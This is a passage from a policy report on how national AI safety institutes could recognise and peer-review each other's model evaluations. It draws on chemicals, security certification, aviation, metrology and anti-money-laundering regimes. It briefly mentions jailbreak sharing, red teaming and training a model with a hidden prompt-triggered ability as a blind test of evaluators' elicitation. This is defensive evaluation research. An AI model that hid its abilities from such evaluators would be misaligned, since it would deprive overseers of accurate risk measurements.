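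AI institutes have parts of a similar system. The Network's best practice document covers some of what the OECD's test methods cover, and its advice on logs resembles GLP's rules on records, but no international programme inspects AI testers. An AI system can also change after it is tested, whereas a pesticide's chemistry stays the same, so data on it remain useful for years. AI institutes have to keep some of their tasks secret, but the OECD can publish its methods in full because a manufacturer cannot make a poison harmless by knowing how laboratories will test it.

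### Security products: a limit on what countries accept

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer states what the product should protect against and which functions do this. A licensed laboratory, which the manufacturer pays, checks these claims. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, other participating countries accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation.

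They therefore accept a narrow conclusion as well as data, which is that a certified product met its stated claims at a stated depth of checking. Buyers still have to decide whether those claims cover the threats they face. Governments may also decline to rely on a foreign certificate when a product will protect classified information.

Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly a product is checked. At higher levels, evaluators look more closely at the product's design and development, and search harder for weaknesses. NATO observes that testing with access to a product's internals may take longer than testing from outside, but can give more confidence in the result.

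The original arrangement, from 2000, covered certificates up to EAL4, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, a report on the reform by the consultancy Corsec. A new version in 2014 lowered the general limit to EAL2. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by Germany's cyber security agency, BSI, explains that the new version also covers certificates based on a "collaborative Protection Profile", a detailed set of requirements and checks for one type of product that experts from several countries write together. Such a profile can go up to EAL4.

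The reformers wanted results that were comparable and repeatable. At EAL4, results depended heavily on the individual laboratory's judgement, and American officials in particular doubted that the same level meant the same thing everywhere. The participants therefore kept broad recognition for shallow checks and required a shared profile for recognition of deeper ones.

A smaller group of European countries went further and recognized each other's certificates at higher levels, including for smart cards, where their laboratories had special expertise. The EU has since created a single scheme, and national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new Common Criteria certificates since March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC*, a blog post by the certification company atsec.

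France and Germany also recognize each other's quicker security certificates, which evaluators complete within a fixed time. The *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, published by the French cyber security agency ANSSI, commits both sides to seek a "consistent and comparable level of assurance" and to improve their methods through open debate. A fixed time would suit AI reviews, which are often short. If two institutes agreed to spend at least ten days on elicitation, neither would need to worry that the other had spent only two.

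For AI, a limit like EAL2 would probably let institutes accept each other's automated tests but not their expert red teaming, which depends much more on the people who do it. But red teaming is expensive and needs scarce experts, so recognizing it would save the most. A shared protocol for one type of red teaming, such as attempts to get help with a specific stage of making a biological weapon, might justify an exception, much as a shared profile does for firewalls.

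### Aviation: reliance before and after the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities come close to accepting each other's conclusions in full. The authority in the manufacturer's home country examines a new aircraft design and certifies that it is safe. The manufacturer then applies to foreign authorities, which decide what to examine themselves. They usually focus on new technology and on points where their rules differ from the home country's. They accept the home authority's findings on everything else and then issue their own certificates. An agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, sets out this procedure in detail and allows many minor design changes without a second review.

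This worked well for a long time because the authorities had similar rules and knew each other's work. Its weakness became clear when one Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so foreign authorities that relied on the FAA were relying partly on the manufacturer, perhaps without knowing how much. During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. An international panel, with experts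 from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concluded in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, which made its importance hard to recognize.

In terms of the four premises, foreign authorities overestimated the rigor of the American review, and parts of that review described a weaker version of MCAS than Boeing delivered. They could have asked for more evidence, but the documents gave them no strong reason to ask about MCAS.

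After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The EU's aviation agency then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, and it did a broader review of the flight controls and its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The European and Canadian authorities also let pilots silence a false stall warning in a way that the FAA did not.

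Regulators kept recognition in place. The European agency said it would still accept much of the FAA's work but would look more closely at safety-critical parts of later American designs. In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

| | Chemicals | Security products | Aircraft |
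|---|---|---|---|
| What countries accept | Test data | A certificate that the product meets its claims | Most findings about the design |
| What they decide themselves | Whether to allow the product | Whether the product suits their needs | Whether to certify the design |
| What supports trust | Common methods and inspected laboratories | Common standard and licensed laboratories | Similar rules and long experience |
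| What went wrong | Fraud by some laboratories | Results at higher levels were hard to compare | Hidden reliance on the manufacturer |
| Main response | Inspections, later a condition of acceptance | Lower limit, with exceptions for shared profiles | More independent checks |

All three arrangements still let a government refuse the product. They also depend on someone assessing the bodies that do the checking, as does a similar agreement among national measurement institutes. The 737 MAX case is the most relevant to AI, because AI institutes also depend on developers for information about complicated software that may change late in development. An institute that accepts another's findings should ask which of those findings came from the developer.

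### Recognition between Britain and the EU

In March 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues published the most specific proposal for AI. They suggest that AISI and the EU AI Office recognize each other's evaluation results and align their methods so that each can recognize the other's risk measurements. Each would still set its own risk thresholds based on domestic priorities and risk tolerance. This is close to the chemicals system, in which a shared study can lead to different decisions.

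The brief also proposes a memorandum of understanding, a policy on which institute evaluates which systems, and regular meetings to interpret results. AISI might lead on new testing methods, while the AI Office worked on standard ones and on fitting them into regulation. Thurnherr and colleagues think AISI's chemical and biological tests in particular could help the AI Office, and help developers show they comply with the AI Act. When they wrote, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations, so at first the AI Office would mostly have been accepting AISI's evaluations.

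AISI and the AI Office have enough in common to make mutual recognition worth trying. Both look at cyber attacks and at chemical and biological weapons, and the AI Office could apply its own limit to a British score. But AISI depends on developers' consent, while the AI Office belongs to a regulator that can fine them. A developer may be less willing to give AISI a model without safeguards if the results could be used in an enforcement case. AISI could reduce this problem by sharing results only with the developer's agreement, but the AI Office would then have to consider whether it was seeing only the favourable ones.

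To avoid this, the developer could agree before testing starts that the AI Office will receive the results whatever they are. Developers might accept this if it saved them from a second round of the same tests.

### Agreements between institutes

Governments have signed several agreements on AI testing, but the published descriptions cover cooperation, not accepting each other's reviews. Under the memorandum Britain and the United States signed in April 2024, their institutes would build a common approach to testing, share information about models' abilities and risks, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to explore staff exchanges, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

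TIME reported that under the memorandum the two governments would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". This exception is broad, because a contract with a developer could prevent AISI from sending a result to Washington even if both governments wanted to share it. The memorandum also did not prevent the White House from trying in September 2026 to delay AISI's access to new models.

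Canada's agreements also fall well short of mutual recognition. *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a Government of Canada briefing note for parliament, describes a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere and a July 2025 partnership with AISI to fund alignment research.

Staff exchanges may be surprisingly useful for recognition. A British official who has spent six months at CAISI knows how its teams choose prompts and how often they read transcripts. This is part of the experience that aviation authorities rely on. Exchanges also don't require any model weights or test questions to leave the building.

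### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already allows limited recognition. For some high-risk AI systems, an independent organisation called a notified body must check compliance before the provider can sell the system. Article 39 lets the EU authorise organisations from countries outside the EU to do this work if their country has an agreement with the EU and they either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

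A foreign organisation under Article 39 would apply European rules, so the EU would be accepting a foreign examiner but not foreign criteria. Because both sides would use the same criteria, the EU would mainly need to check how rigorous the organisation's reviews are. This arrangement would do little to bring the other country's laws and the EU's closer together.

Article 39 also does not cover most of the products that national institutes review. Notified bodies check certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric systems and AI safety components in regulated products. The AI Office reviews general-purpose models for systemic risk, and providers of many other high-risk systems, including hiring systems, check compliance themselves. AISI therefore could not use Article 39 to clear a frontier model for the European market.

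### What institutes could tell each other

Institutes cannot recognize findings that they never see. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts information into three groups based on whether it is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or endanger national security. The last column of the table adds what each group would mean for recognition.

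| Information | Thurnherr's advice for Britain and the United States | Use in recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of incidents, lessons about running an institute | Share with the Network by default | Helps institutes judge each other's methods |
| Test results after launch, detailed methods, early research, risk forecasts | Decide case by case | Lets institutes accept findings on released models |
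| Test results before launch, early access to models, weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Do not share with the Network by default, but perhaps with trusted allies | Necessary for accepting findings before release |

Under this advice, two or three close allies might receive the information they need to recognize a pre-deployment review before release, but the Network as a whole normally would not. The other members could recognize the findings after launch and use them to warn the public or decide whether to buy a product, but it would be too late to influence the release.

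Sharing results helps countries without frontier developers. Thurnherr argues that sharing them also benefits Britain and the United States, because agreement about risks makes it harder for developers to move to the country with the weakest standards.

The risk of leaks grows with the number of recipients. If each institute independently had a 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. This is a strong argument for keeping dangerous test questions within a small group, but not for withholding a score and a description of the test.

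Industry has its own version of these groups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would make the research question, general method, main findings and limitations of a study public. Trusted networks would also see full threat models and detailed analysis. Training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model would stay private. The right group for many of these items, including the main findings, may depend on the results. Restricting a finding that would help an attacker is sensible, but it makes the public record hard to interpret because readers may see mostly the reassuring results.

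### Contracts and classified tests

Developers own much of the sensitive information in a review. If AISI shares too much of it, developers can refuse to hand over their next model. Thurnherr expects keeping developers cooperative to matter less if institutes gain legal powers to demand information. Until then, an institute that wants foreign counterparts to accept its work has to agree with the developer in advance on what it can share. The access agreement could specify which institutes will receive results, what they will receive and when.

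Classification is harder to overcome by negotiation. The NSA's benchmark for cyber abilities is classified, so most foreign institutes cannot see its tasks or check how hard the testers tried. Governments also usually forbid allies to pass on classified material they receive without permission, so even if AISI saw the American results, it might be unable to show them to Canada or the EU.

Secrecy makes recognition riskier than it has to be. The data behind a review are the most sensitive part and the conclusion is the easiest to release, so a government that keeps its tests secret may share only the conclusion with its allies. Accepting a conclusion without the data requires the most trust.

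The United States has at times restricted even its unclassified work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing and sharing its work within the government. It still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July.

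The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the secret American framework in August. It accepted that officials must keep some details from attackers, but argued that a secret review gives no real assurance to people who worry about AI safety. They may suspect that a company was approved because of its political connections, or refused as a punishment. Foreign officials have the same problem, and they are even less likely to learn the truth from a court case or a leak.

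### Openness with exceptions

In February 2026, UK AISI listed questions that the Network had left open, including what evaluators should and should not share. In July, the Canadian institute proposed that evaluators be as open as possible by default and withhold only what could help attackers, compromise safety or spoil a test.

ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should receive enough information to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the Network, could receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of any weaknesses to repair them. If an institute cannot publish a dataset, it can describe how it built and checked the questions and perhaps include harmless invented examples. Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest, which would be useful when a government reviews a product from its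 own country's industry.

The Canadian institute would let evaluators send successful jailbreak methods securely to members of the Network, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would keep specific weaknesses private. The right choice probably depends on whether the developer can fix the weakness quickly. Other institutes lose little by waiting for a quick repair, but they need to know about a weakness the developer can't fix quickly, because it will affect their own public too.

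An institute could publish or share a short record with each finding. The record would list the model version, the risk, whether safeguards were on, the time spent on elicitation, the score with its uncertainty, and the limit the institute applied. It would also separate the institute's own measurements from information the developer supplied. None of this would reveal test questions. A foreign institute could use the record to decide whether to accept the score, ask to read the logs in a secure room, or run the test again.

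## Peer review of the reviewing bodies

An institute that receives a finding from abroad often has only a short summary from which to judge how carefully its counterpart worked. Peer review could provide more information. Experts from other countries would read the counterpart's completed reviews, question its staff and report on how well it does its work.

Repeating a test is narrower than peer review, because it checks one score for one model. If a second institute reruns a hacking test and gets the same result, it learns that the first institute got that test right, but not whether the first institute's staff usually read transcripts or whether a minister can change their reports. Internal reviewers, such as the second British lawyer who reads each weapons review, can catch slips but may share the office's habits. Peer review also differs from auditing a developer, because it would assess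 the assessors themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) deals with outside assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices, and lists government institutes among the assessors.

### How measurement institutes check each other

Most countries have an institute that maintains national standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt, and calibrates instruments for industry. In 1999 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) set up an arrangement under which these institutes recognize each other's calibration certificates. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) maintains the arrangement's public database. Representatives of 98 institutes had signed the arrangement by April 2015, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015).

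An institute gains recognition for particular capabilities, not for its work as a whole. Each capability consists of a quantity, a range and an uncertainty. For example, an institute might declare that it can calibrate weights of 1 to 10 kilograms with an uncertainty of 1 milligram. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) explains how other institutes check such a claim.

The first step is comparison measurements, in which several institutes measure the same thing, such as a weight sent between laboratories. CIPM's expert committees choose comparisons that test the main techniques in each field. An institute must revise its claim to fit the results if its measurement differs from the others by more than its declared uncertainty can explain, as judged by the *E*ₙ statistic.

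The institute's quality system, which covers procedures such as keeping records and correcting errors, must also meet an international standard for laboratories. A regional organisation of measurement institutes reviews this system. Under BIPM's *Quality management systems in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the institute should first show a panel of experts its system, including its internal audits, complaint statistics and responses to faulty work. It then reports every year on anything that could affect its capabilities, such as the departure of key staff or a poor comparison result. A full review follows at least every five years. In June, Yamazawa (2026) was still presenting these guidelines to institutes in *CIPM MRA Requirements (Quality Management Systems)*.

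Finally, experts from the institute's own region and then from other regions examine the declared capability. If they all approve, BIPM publishes it in the database, and the other signatories recognize it as stated there.

BIPM's documents differ on how often reviewers visit. The 2021 guidelines treat visits as one option, which some regions use only when their normal procedures leave doubts. Elsewhere, BIPM writes that every region has a policy of visits but may waive them if suitable experts have already inspected the institute for accreditation. EURAMET's *On-site visits by external technical experts* describes a European project for outside specialists to visit two Lithuanian institutes and examine their laboratories' capabilities, including their declared uncertainties. The visitors should normally have at least five years' experience in a relevant measurement service. Their report must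 explain any significant disagreement with the institute, which vague compromise wording might otherwise hide.

This system takes a lot of work. The Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) reports almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared capabilities. One aim of the review, according to the OECD's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, was to keep the arrangement sustainable. AI institutes would have far fewer capabilities to declare, but their tests go out of date much faster than a method for weighing a kilogram.

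### How governments rate each other on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Its members evaluate each other against these standards. FATF (2024) describes the procedure in detail.

A team has five or six assessors, mostly from other member countries. They include at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. All must complete a training course, sign a confidentiality agreement and disclose potential conflicts of interest.

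The assessors rate both a country's rules and how well they work. For the rules, they check whether the country has the laws and institutions that the standards require, and rate the country from non-compliant to compliant. For effectiveness, they use statistics, case studies and interviews to rate 11 outcomes from low to high. A country that requires its banks to report suspicious payments may therefore rate well on its rules but badly on effectiveness if the police never use the reports.

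The country and FATF's staff agree on a timetable at least 18 months before FATF's members discuss the report. Seven months before the visit, the country sends in its information, and FATF asks other governments what it has been like to work with that country. The visit usually lasts 13 to 16 working days. Assessors can talk to banks and other businesses without officials present if the officials might inhibit them.

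The country comments on two drafts. Three outside reviewers, from countries other than the assessors', also read the second draft. They cannot change the report, but the assessors must answer their substantive comments. All the members then discuss the report and can change its text only by consensus, so a government that dislikes a rating cannot remove it with the support of only a few other members. FATF normally publishes the report within six weeks of its adoption.

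In the current round, which FATF (2022) planned as a six-year cycle, countries have three years to correct the main weaknesses. If a member does not, FATF sends a delegation to meet its ministers, and may then criticise it publicly or suspend its membership. Countries with the most serious weaknesses face closer monitoring. FATF can name these countries, ask governments to have their banks take extra care when dealing with them and, in the worst cases, call for countermeasures.

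The effects of the evaluations are less well documented than their procedures. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, a FATF report found continuing problems with investigating and prosecuting financial crime and with identifying the real owners of companies. FATF responded by making evaluations more frequent and focusing follow-up on results. This is evidence that the evaluations can expose weaknesses, including in FATF's own process, but it does not establish that they reduce money laundering. That would be hard to prove because nobody knows how much money laundering takes place.

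### What a peer review of an AI institute would involve

The Network is too small to use teams as large as FATF's. If five assessors and two of the outside reviewers each came from a different member, the review would need people from seven of the nine institutes not under review. Three assessors would be more practical: one who knows the main risk the institute tests for, one who knows elicitation and statistics, and one who has managed reviews. Two readers who aren't on the team could check the draft, with at least one from outside the Network, perhaps from a university or measurement institute. Nobody should assess an institute's work on a model from a developer in their own country.

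The team would also need a standard. NAAIMES wrote its July 2026 guidance for organisations that test models, but the team could use much of it as a checklist. Assessors could look in a file for a definition of what the institute meant to measure, a record of each change to the prompts, and a comparison of the automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. The Network has no common limits for dangerous abilities, so the team could not rate an institute's limit as too high or too low, but it could check whether the institute had set the limit before testing and explained it.

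The team should choose which completed reviews to read, because an institute would tend to offer its best. Suppose an institute has completed 12 reviews, and three contain a serious fault. If the team draws four at random, it has about a 75% chance of finding at least one faulty review. If it draws six, the chance rises to 91%. An institute that may withhold three reviews on secrecy grounds can hide all the faulty ones, so the published report should include the number of reviews withheld and the reasons.

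Files record only what the staff did, so the team could run a blind retest to find out what they miss. It would take an open-weight model that it had already tested thoroughly, give it an invented name and ask the institute to review it in the usual way. The team could also train the model to have an ability that appears only with suitable prompts and tools. Nobody had a reference value for Llama in the 2024 pilot, and this would partly solve that problem because the team would know what it had put into the model. An artificial ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so the result would be only a partial measure of the institute's skill in elicitation.

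Assessors could then rate rigor, independence and transparency, each on paper and in practice. Independence is part of rigor, but deserves its own rating because it requires different evidence. Assessors can find weak prompts in the logs, but may learn about political pressure only from private interviews with staff. For transparency, they could ask whether the institute discloses enough for others to understand its results, trust them and use them responsibly, which is the aim ISED sets for evaluators.

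The Network would publish the ratings, the reasons for them and any reply from the institute, but not test questions or developers' secrets. A six-year cycle would be too slow. Belfield expects that institutes will have to reassess and improve their evaluation methods for each generation of models. A full review every three years, with a short annual report on changes in staff and methods, would be a reasonable compromise.

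### A review of one imagined institute

Suppose a country called Arlen has an institute with 25 technical staff. The institute tests models for hacking and chemical risks and has completed 12 reviews. Three assessors from Canada, Japan and France spend two weeks there and draw four files at random.

The manual requires ten days of elicitation for each model, but two of the four files record only three. In one chemical review, nobody had compared the automated grader with human experts. The files also show that Arlen's industry ministry, which funds local AI companies, received every draft before the director signed it. In private interviews, no staff member recalled the ministry changing a finding.

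For the blind retest, the institute runs 200 hacking tasks on the disguised model and reports a score of 52%. The assessors had got 70% on a similar set. If the two sets are independent, the 18-point difference is nearly four times its standard error of 4.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The logs show that Arlen's staff spent one day on prompts and never gave the model a debugging tool. When the assessors ask them to continue for three more days, the score rises to 67%, so the staff evidently know how to test the model but stopped too early.

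| | On paper | In practice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigor | High | Moderate | Good manual, but rushed elicitation and one unchecked grader |
| Independence | Low | Substantial | Ministry sees drafts early, but no sign that it changed any |
| Transparency | Substantial | Low | Policy favours publication, but only three of 12 summaries are public |

The assessors recommend that the director sign each report before the ministry sees it, and that every hacking review run for the full ten days. The published report includes Arlen's reply that its law entitles the ministry to see drafts.

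The Network could then recognize particular capabilities, as the measurement institutes do. It might list Arlen's automated chemical tests once the institute has checked the grader, and leave out its hacking tests until the institute passes another blind retest. Other institutes could use this list to decide which of Arlen's scores to accept. An overall grade would be less useful because it would average a reliable test with an unreliable one.

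### Allies, rehearsals, costs and secrets

Reviewers may go easy on an ally, or on an institute that will soon review their own. FATF tries to prevent this by having conflict-of-interest rules, using outside reviewers and requiring consensus to change a report. Experts who monitor the weakest countries must also make their assessments without instructions from their own governments. These safeguards are sensible, but FATF's procedures contain no evidence of how well they work. The risk is probably greater in the Network, because the same few people would meet repeatedly and NIST says that CAISI will advocate for US interests there. A blind retest helps because its result is a number, which is harder to soften than a paragraph about an institute's culture.

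Institutes may also change their practices before an assessment just to get a better result. FATF counts any law in effect by the end of its visit, and a government normally agrees on the timetable about nine months ahead, so it may have time to pass one. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, complains that countries can avoid being re-rated on standards that FATF has tightened since they met them. The 2024 procedures require a fresh assessment against every revised standard at follow-up, which seems to close this gap. An AI institute could rewrite its manual before a visit, but it could not easily improve reviews it had already completed if it had kept the original logs. This is another reason for assessors to pick completed reviews at random.

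Peer review would burden some countries more than others. In an early draft, FATF called a minimum contribution of five assessors "a huge effort for smaller countries". Its 2024 rules set each member's minimum by a formula and charge members that have not met it by June 2031. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has far less.

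By a rough estimate, supplying reviewers to the Network would take little of each member's staff time. If three assessors spend 25 days each on a review and two readers spend five days each, a review takes 85 working days. Reviewing ten members every three years would take about 283 days a year, or 28 per member. That is a negligible share of AISI's capacity and about 2.5% of the capacity of an institute with five technical staff.

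Being reviewed would be harder for the small institute. If it spent 100 working days on preparation, it would lose about 9% of its capacity that year. Remote interviews would reduce travel, and measurement institutes in the Americas have had guidance on remote assessment since the pandemic (SIM, *Guidance for performing and conducting remote assessments at National Metrology Institutes*, 2020). Wealthier members could also pay some of the costs.

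A low rating may reflect a lack of resources more than poor work. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own. Assessors should say when an institute lacks the means to run a test, because its staff cannot fix that by working more carefully. FATF makes some allowance of this kind by generally giving the least developed countries under its closest monitoring two years, instead of one, to make initial improvements.

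Secrecy is the most difficult objection. FATF deals with it partly by accepting redacted documents, and its list of bodies to meet includes intelligence and security services "if relevant". Governments have therefore agreed to some foreign scrutiny in a field that involves secret work. But FATF's assessors can learn a lot from conviction statistics and closed cases, whereas judging a classified hacking benchmark requires seeing the tasks. The NSA would almost certainly refuse to show them to a team drawn from the whole Network. It might show them to cleared experts from a few close allies, but they are also the reviewers most likely to be lenient.

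A peer review of the United States could still cover CAISI's unclassified work, as long as the reviewers stated plainly in their report that they had not examined the classified programme. Otherwise a good rating for CAISI might lend credibility to tests that no foreign reviewer had seen. Developers' secrets are easier to handle, because an institute's access agreements can allow peer reviewers to read the files on its premises.

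### What the Network already does

Several of the Network's activities, and an exchange that two of its members planned, come close to peer review.

| Activity | What others can learn about an institute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | How it tests a model under agreed conditions | A look at its own completed reviews |
| Common guidance | What members consider good practice | A check on whether they follow it |
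| Meetings | What it chooses to present | Independent questions and a published report |
| Staff exchanges, which Britain and the United States planned in 2024 | How it works from day to day | Findings that third countries can use |

The joint tests come closest to peer review. In the 2024 pilot, the three institutes read each other's logs and found an error in Singapore's score. But each institute knew which model it was testing and that the others would look at its results, so the pilot did not show how the institutes work when they don't expect others to check. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one of July 2025.

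At the Network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members demonstrated tools, including AISI's new Engineering Playbook, and discussed the difficulties of testing agents. AISI's account mentions no plan for members to examine each other's reviews. However, AISI records that members have already agreed that evaluators should report their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results, a principle that would justify such a plan.

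Two institutes could try this without waiting for the other eight. Each could show a small team from the other its complete file on one open-weight model, and both could publish the teams' findings. Because such a model is already public, and testing it often requires no access agreement with a developer, the institutes would have few reasons to withhold the file.

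## Whether reviews should be made alike, or replaced by common rules

Joint tests, common guidance, recognition and peer review can all make national reviews more consistent. One objection is that differences between reviews may be useful, in which case governments should keep some of them. Another is that making reviews consistent may not go far enough, because governments with an interest in the product would still make the decisions.

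### How much a second, different review adds

Suppose two institutes review the same models, and each misses a given danger 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Making their reviews identical would more than triple that figure, to 30%, because both would miss the same dangers.

Real institutes probably fall somewhere in between. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both institutes miss a danger is 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

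| Correlation between errors | Both miss the danger | Gain from the second review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 21.0 points |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 16.8 points |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 points |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 30.0% | None |

The two teams' misses can be highly correlated even if the teams never speak to each other, because some dangers are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 80% of dangers are easy to find and each institute misses 15% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each institute misses 90% of them. Each institute still misses 30% overall, but both miss 18% of dangers, twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent. A third review of the same kind would lower the share that everyone misses only to about 15%, because nearly all the remaining dangers are hard for all three institutes.

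Variety therefore helps most when different institutes tend to miss different dangers. A team that runs thousands of automated hacking tasks has different blind spots from a team of biologists who question the model by hand. If each team is good at finding the dangers that the other tends to miss, the share of dangers that both miss could fall below 9%.

The joint exercises did not measure this correlation between national institutes. It is probably fairly high, since the institutes share tests and software and depend on the same developers for information. They could estimate it by extending the blind retest proposed for peer review to several institutes and counting the hidden abilities that all of them miss.

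### Languages, risk tolerance and early standards

Governments also have reasons to want different reviews. A team that tested only in English would have missed how poorly some models resisted jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The same ability could also do more harm in some countries than in others. A government whose hospitals run old, poorly protected software may reasonably set a stricter limit on hacking ability than one that has replaced its systems. A single limit would force either the first to accept more risk than it wants or the second to reject a product it would have allowed.

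Adopting a standard too early can also commit governments to a poor method. If they had written the token limit from the exercise on agents into a standard, reviewers might now be cutting off more capable models before they finished their tasks. Every country would then report the same misleadingly low score, so comparing scores would not reveal the error.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related case for competition. It proposes that a government authorise several private bodies to oversee AI developers. Each body could withdraw a developer's legal protection if the developer broke that body's rules. Competition would let the bodies experiment, and some could specialise, for instance in startups that sell agents. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. The proposal still favours some consistency, as its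 private bodies would work across American state lines so that developers would not face different rules in every state.

### When a common method is better

The example of the two institutes leaves out the possibility that working together improves their methods. If cooperation produced a common method that missed 15% of dangers, two identical reviews would together miss 15%. That is better than the 19.5% that two different reviews would together miss if each missed 30% and their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

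Much of the present variety also comes from differences in budgets, laws and staff, and nobody designed it to cover blind spots. Singapore's first score on GSM8K differed from the American one because of faults in the testing, and nothing of value was lost by correcting them. A Chinese test of political content is very different from a British test of hacking, but it would not help Britain find a hacking danger that its own test had missed.

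More reviews also mean more false alarms. If two independent reviews each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, 19% of safe models will be flagged at least once. A developer that needed both institutes' approval would face nearly twice as many mistaken delays.

The largest weakness in the case for variety is that a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose one country's institute finds a dangerous ability and another country's institute clears the model. The developer can launch in the second country, and an attacker there can use the model against the first. The 9% figure assumes that a discovery by either institute prevents the harm, but no international rule currently requires the second government even to look at the first one's evidence.

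### The campaign for rules on autonomous weapons

In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners have argued for common rules, while some governments saw better national weapons reviews as an answer. Article 36, a British campaign group with the same name as the treaty provision, replied in a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks that national reviews were not enough.

The group points out that only a state that is considering an autonomous weapon will review it. That state need not tell anyone about the review, and other countries have no formal way to comment or object, although the weapon may change how wars are fought everywhere. Agreeing on best practice would let outsiders contribute ideas, but the state would not have to follow them. Even with more consistent procedures, the government that wants the weapon would therefore still make the decision.

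The group also thinks reviewers are given the wrong question. They usually examine one weapon at a time and ask whether existing law forbids it, but the group's broader worry is that humans will gradually lose control over the use of force. Each approval can serve as a precedent for the next, so governments could end up with weapons they would have rejected if they had considered the change as a whole. The group thinks small teams made up mostly of lawyers should not be deciding the future of warfare.

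Finally, the group noted in 2016 that international law contained no agreed rule on how much human control a weapon needs. Reviewers in different countries therefore had no common basis for judging the most important issue. An international rule would supply that basis and make national reviews more consistent. The group welcomed better reviews of all weapons, but feared that improving them first would take time and resources away from work on a treaty.

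Some of this criticism is hard to assess. The paper reports a lack of evidence that national reviews have stopped problematic weapons. But a military service may withdraw its request before reviewers can refuse it, as in the Netherlands, so outsiders would see little such evidence even if the reviews worked well. The argument about who decides is stronger because it would hold even if every review were excellent.

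Testing may also be unable to settle whether an autonomous weapon should be approved. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, cautions that simulations can only indicate how simpler, predictable systems will behave. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. If so, two countries could agree on how to test such a weapon and still lack the evidence to approve it.

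### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

The campaigners' best opportunity was the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

Many states supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states declared that a set of draft rules was ready for negotiation, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36. The group supported negotiations even though the draft lacked the ban it wanted on autonomous weapons that target people. In October 2026, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude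 by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

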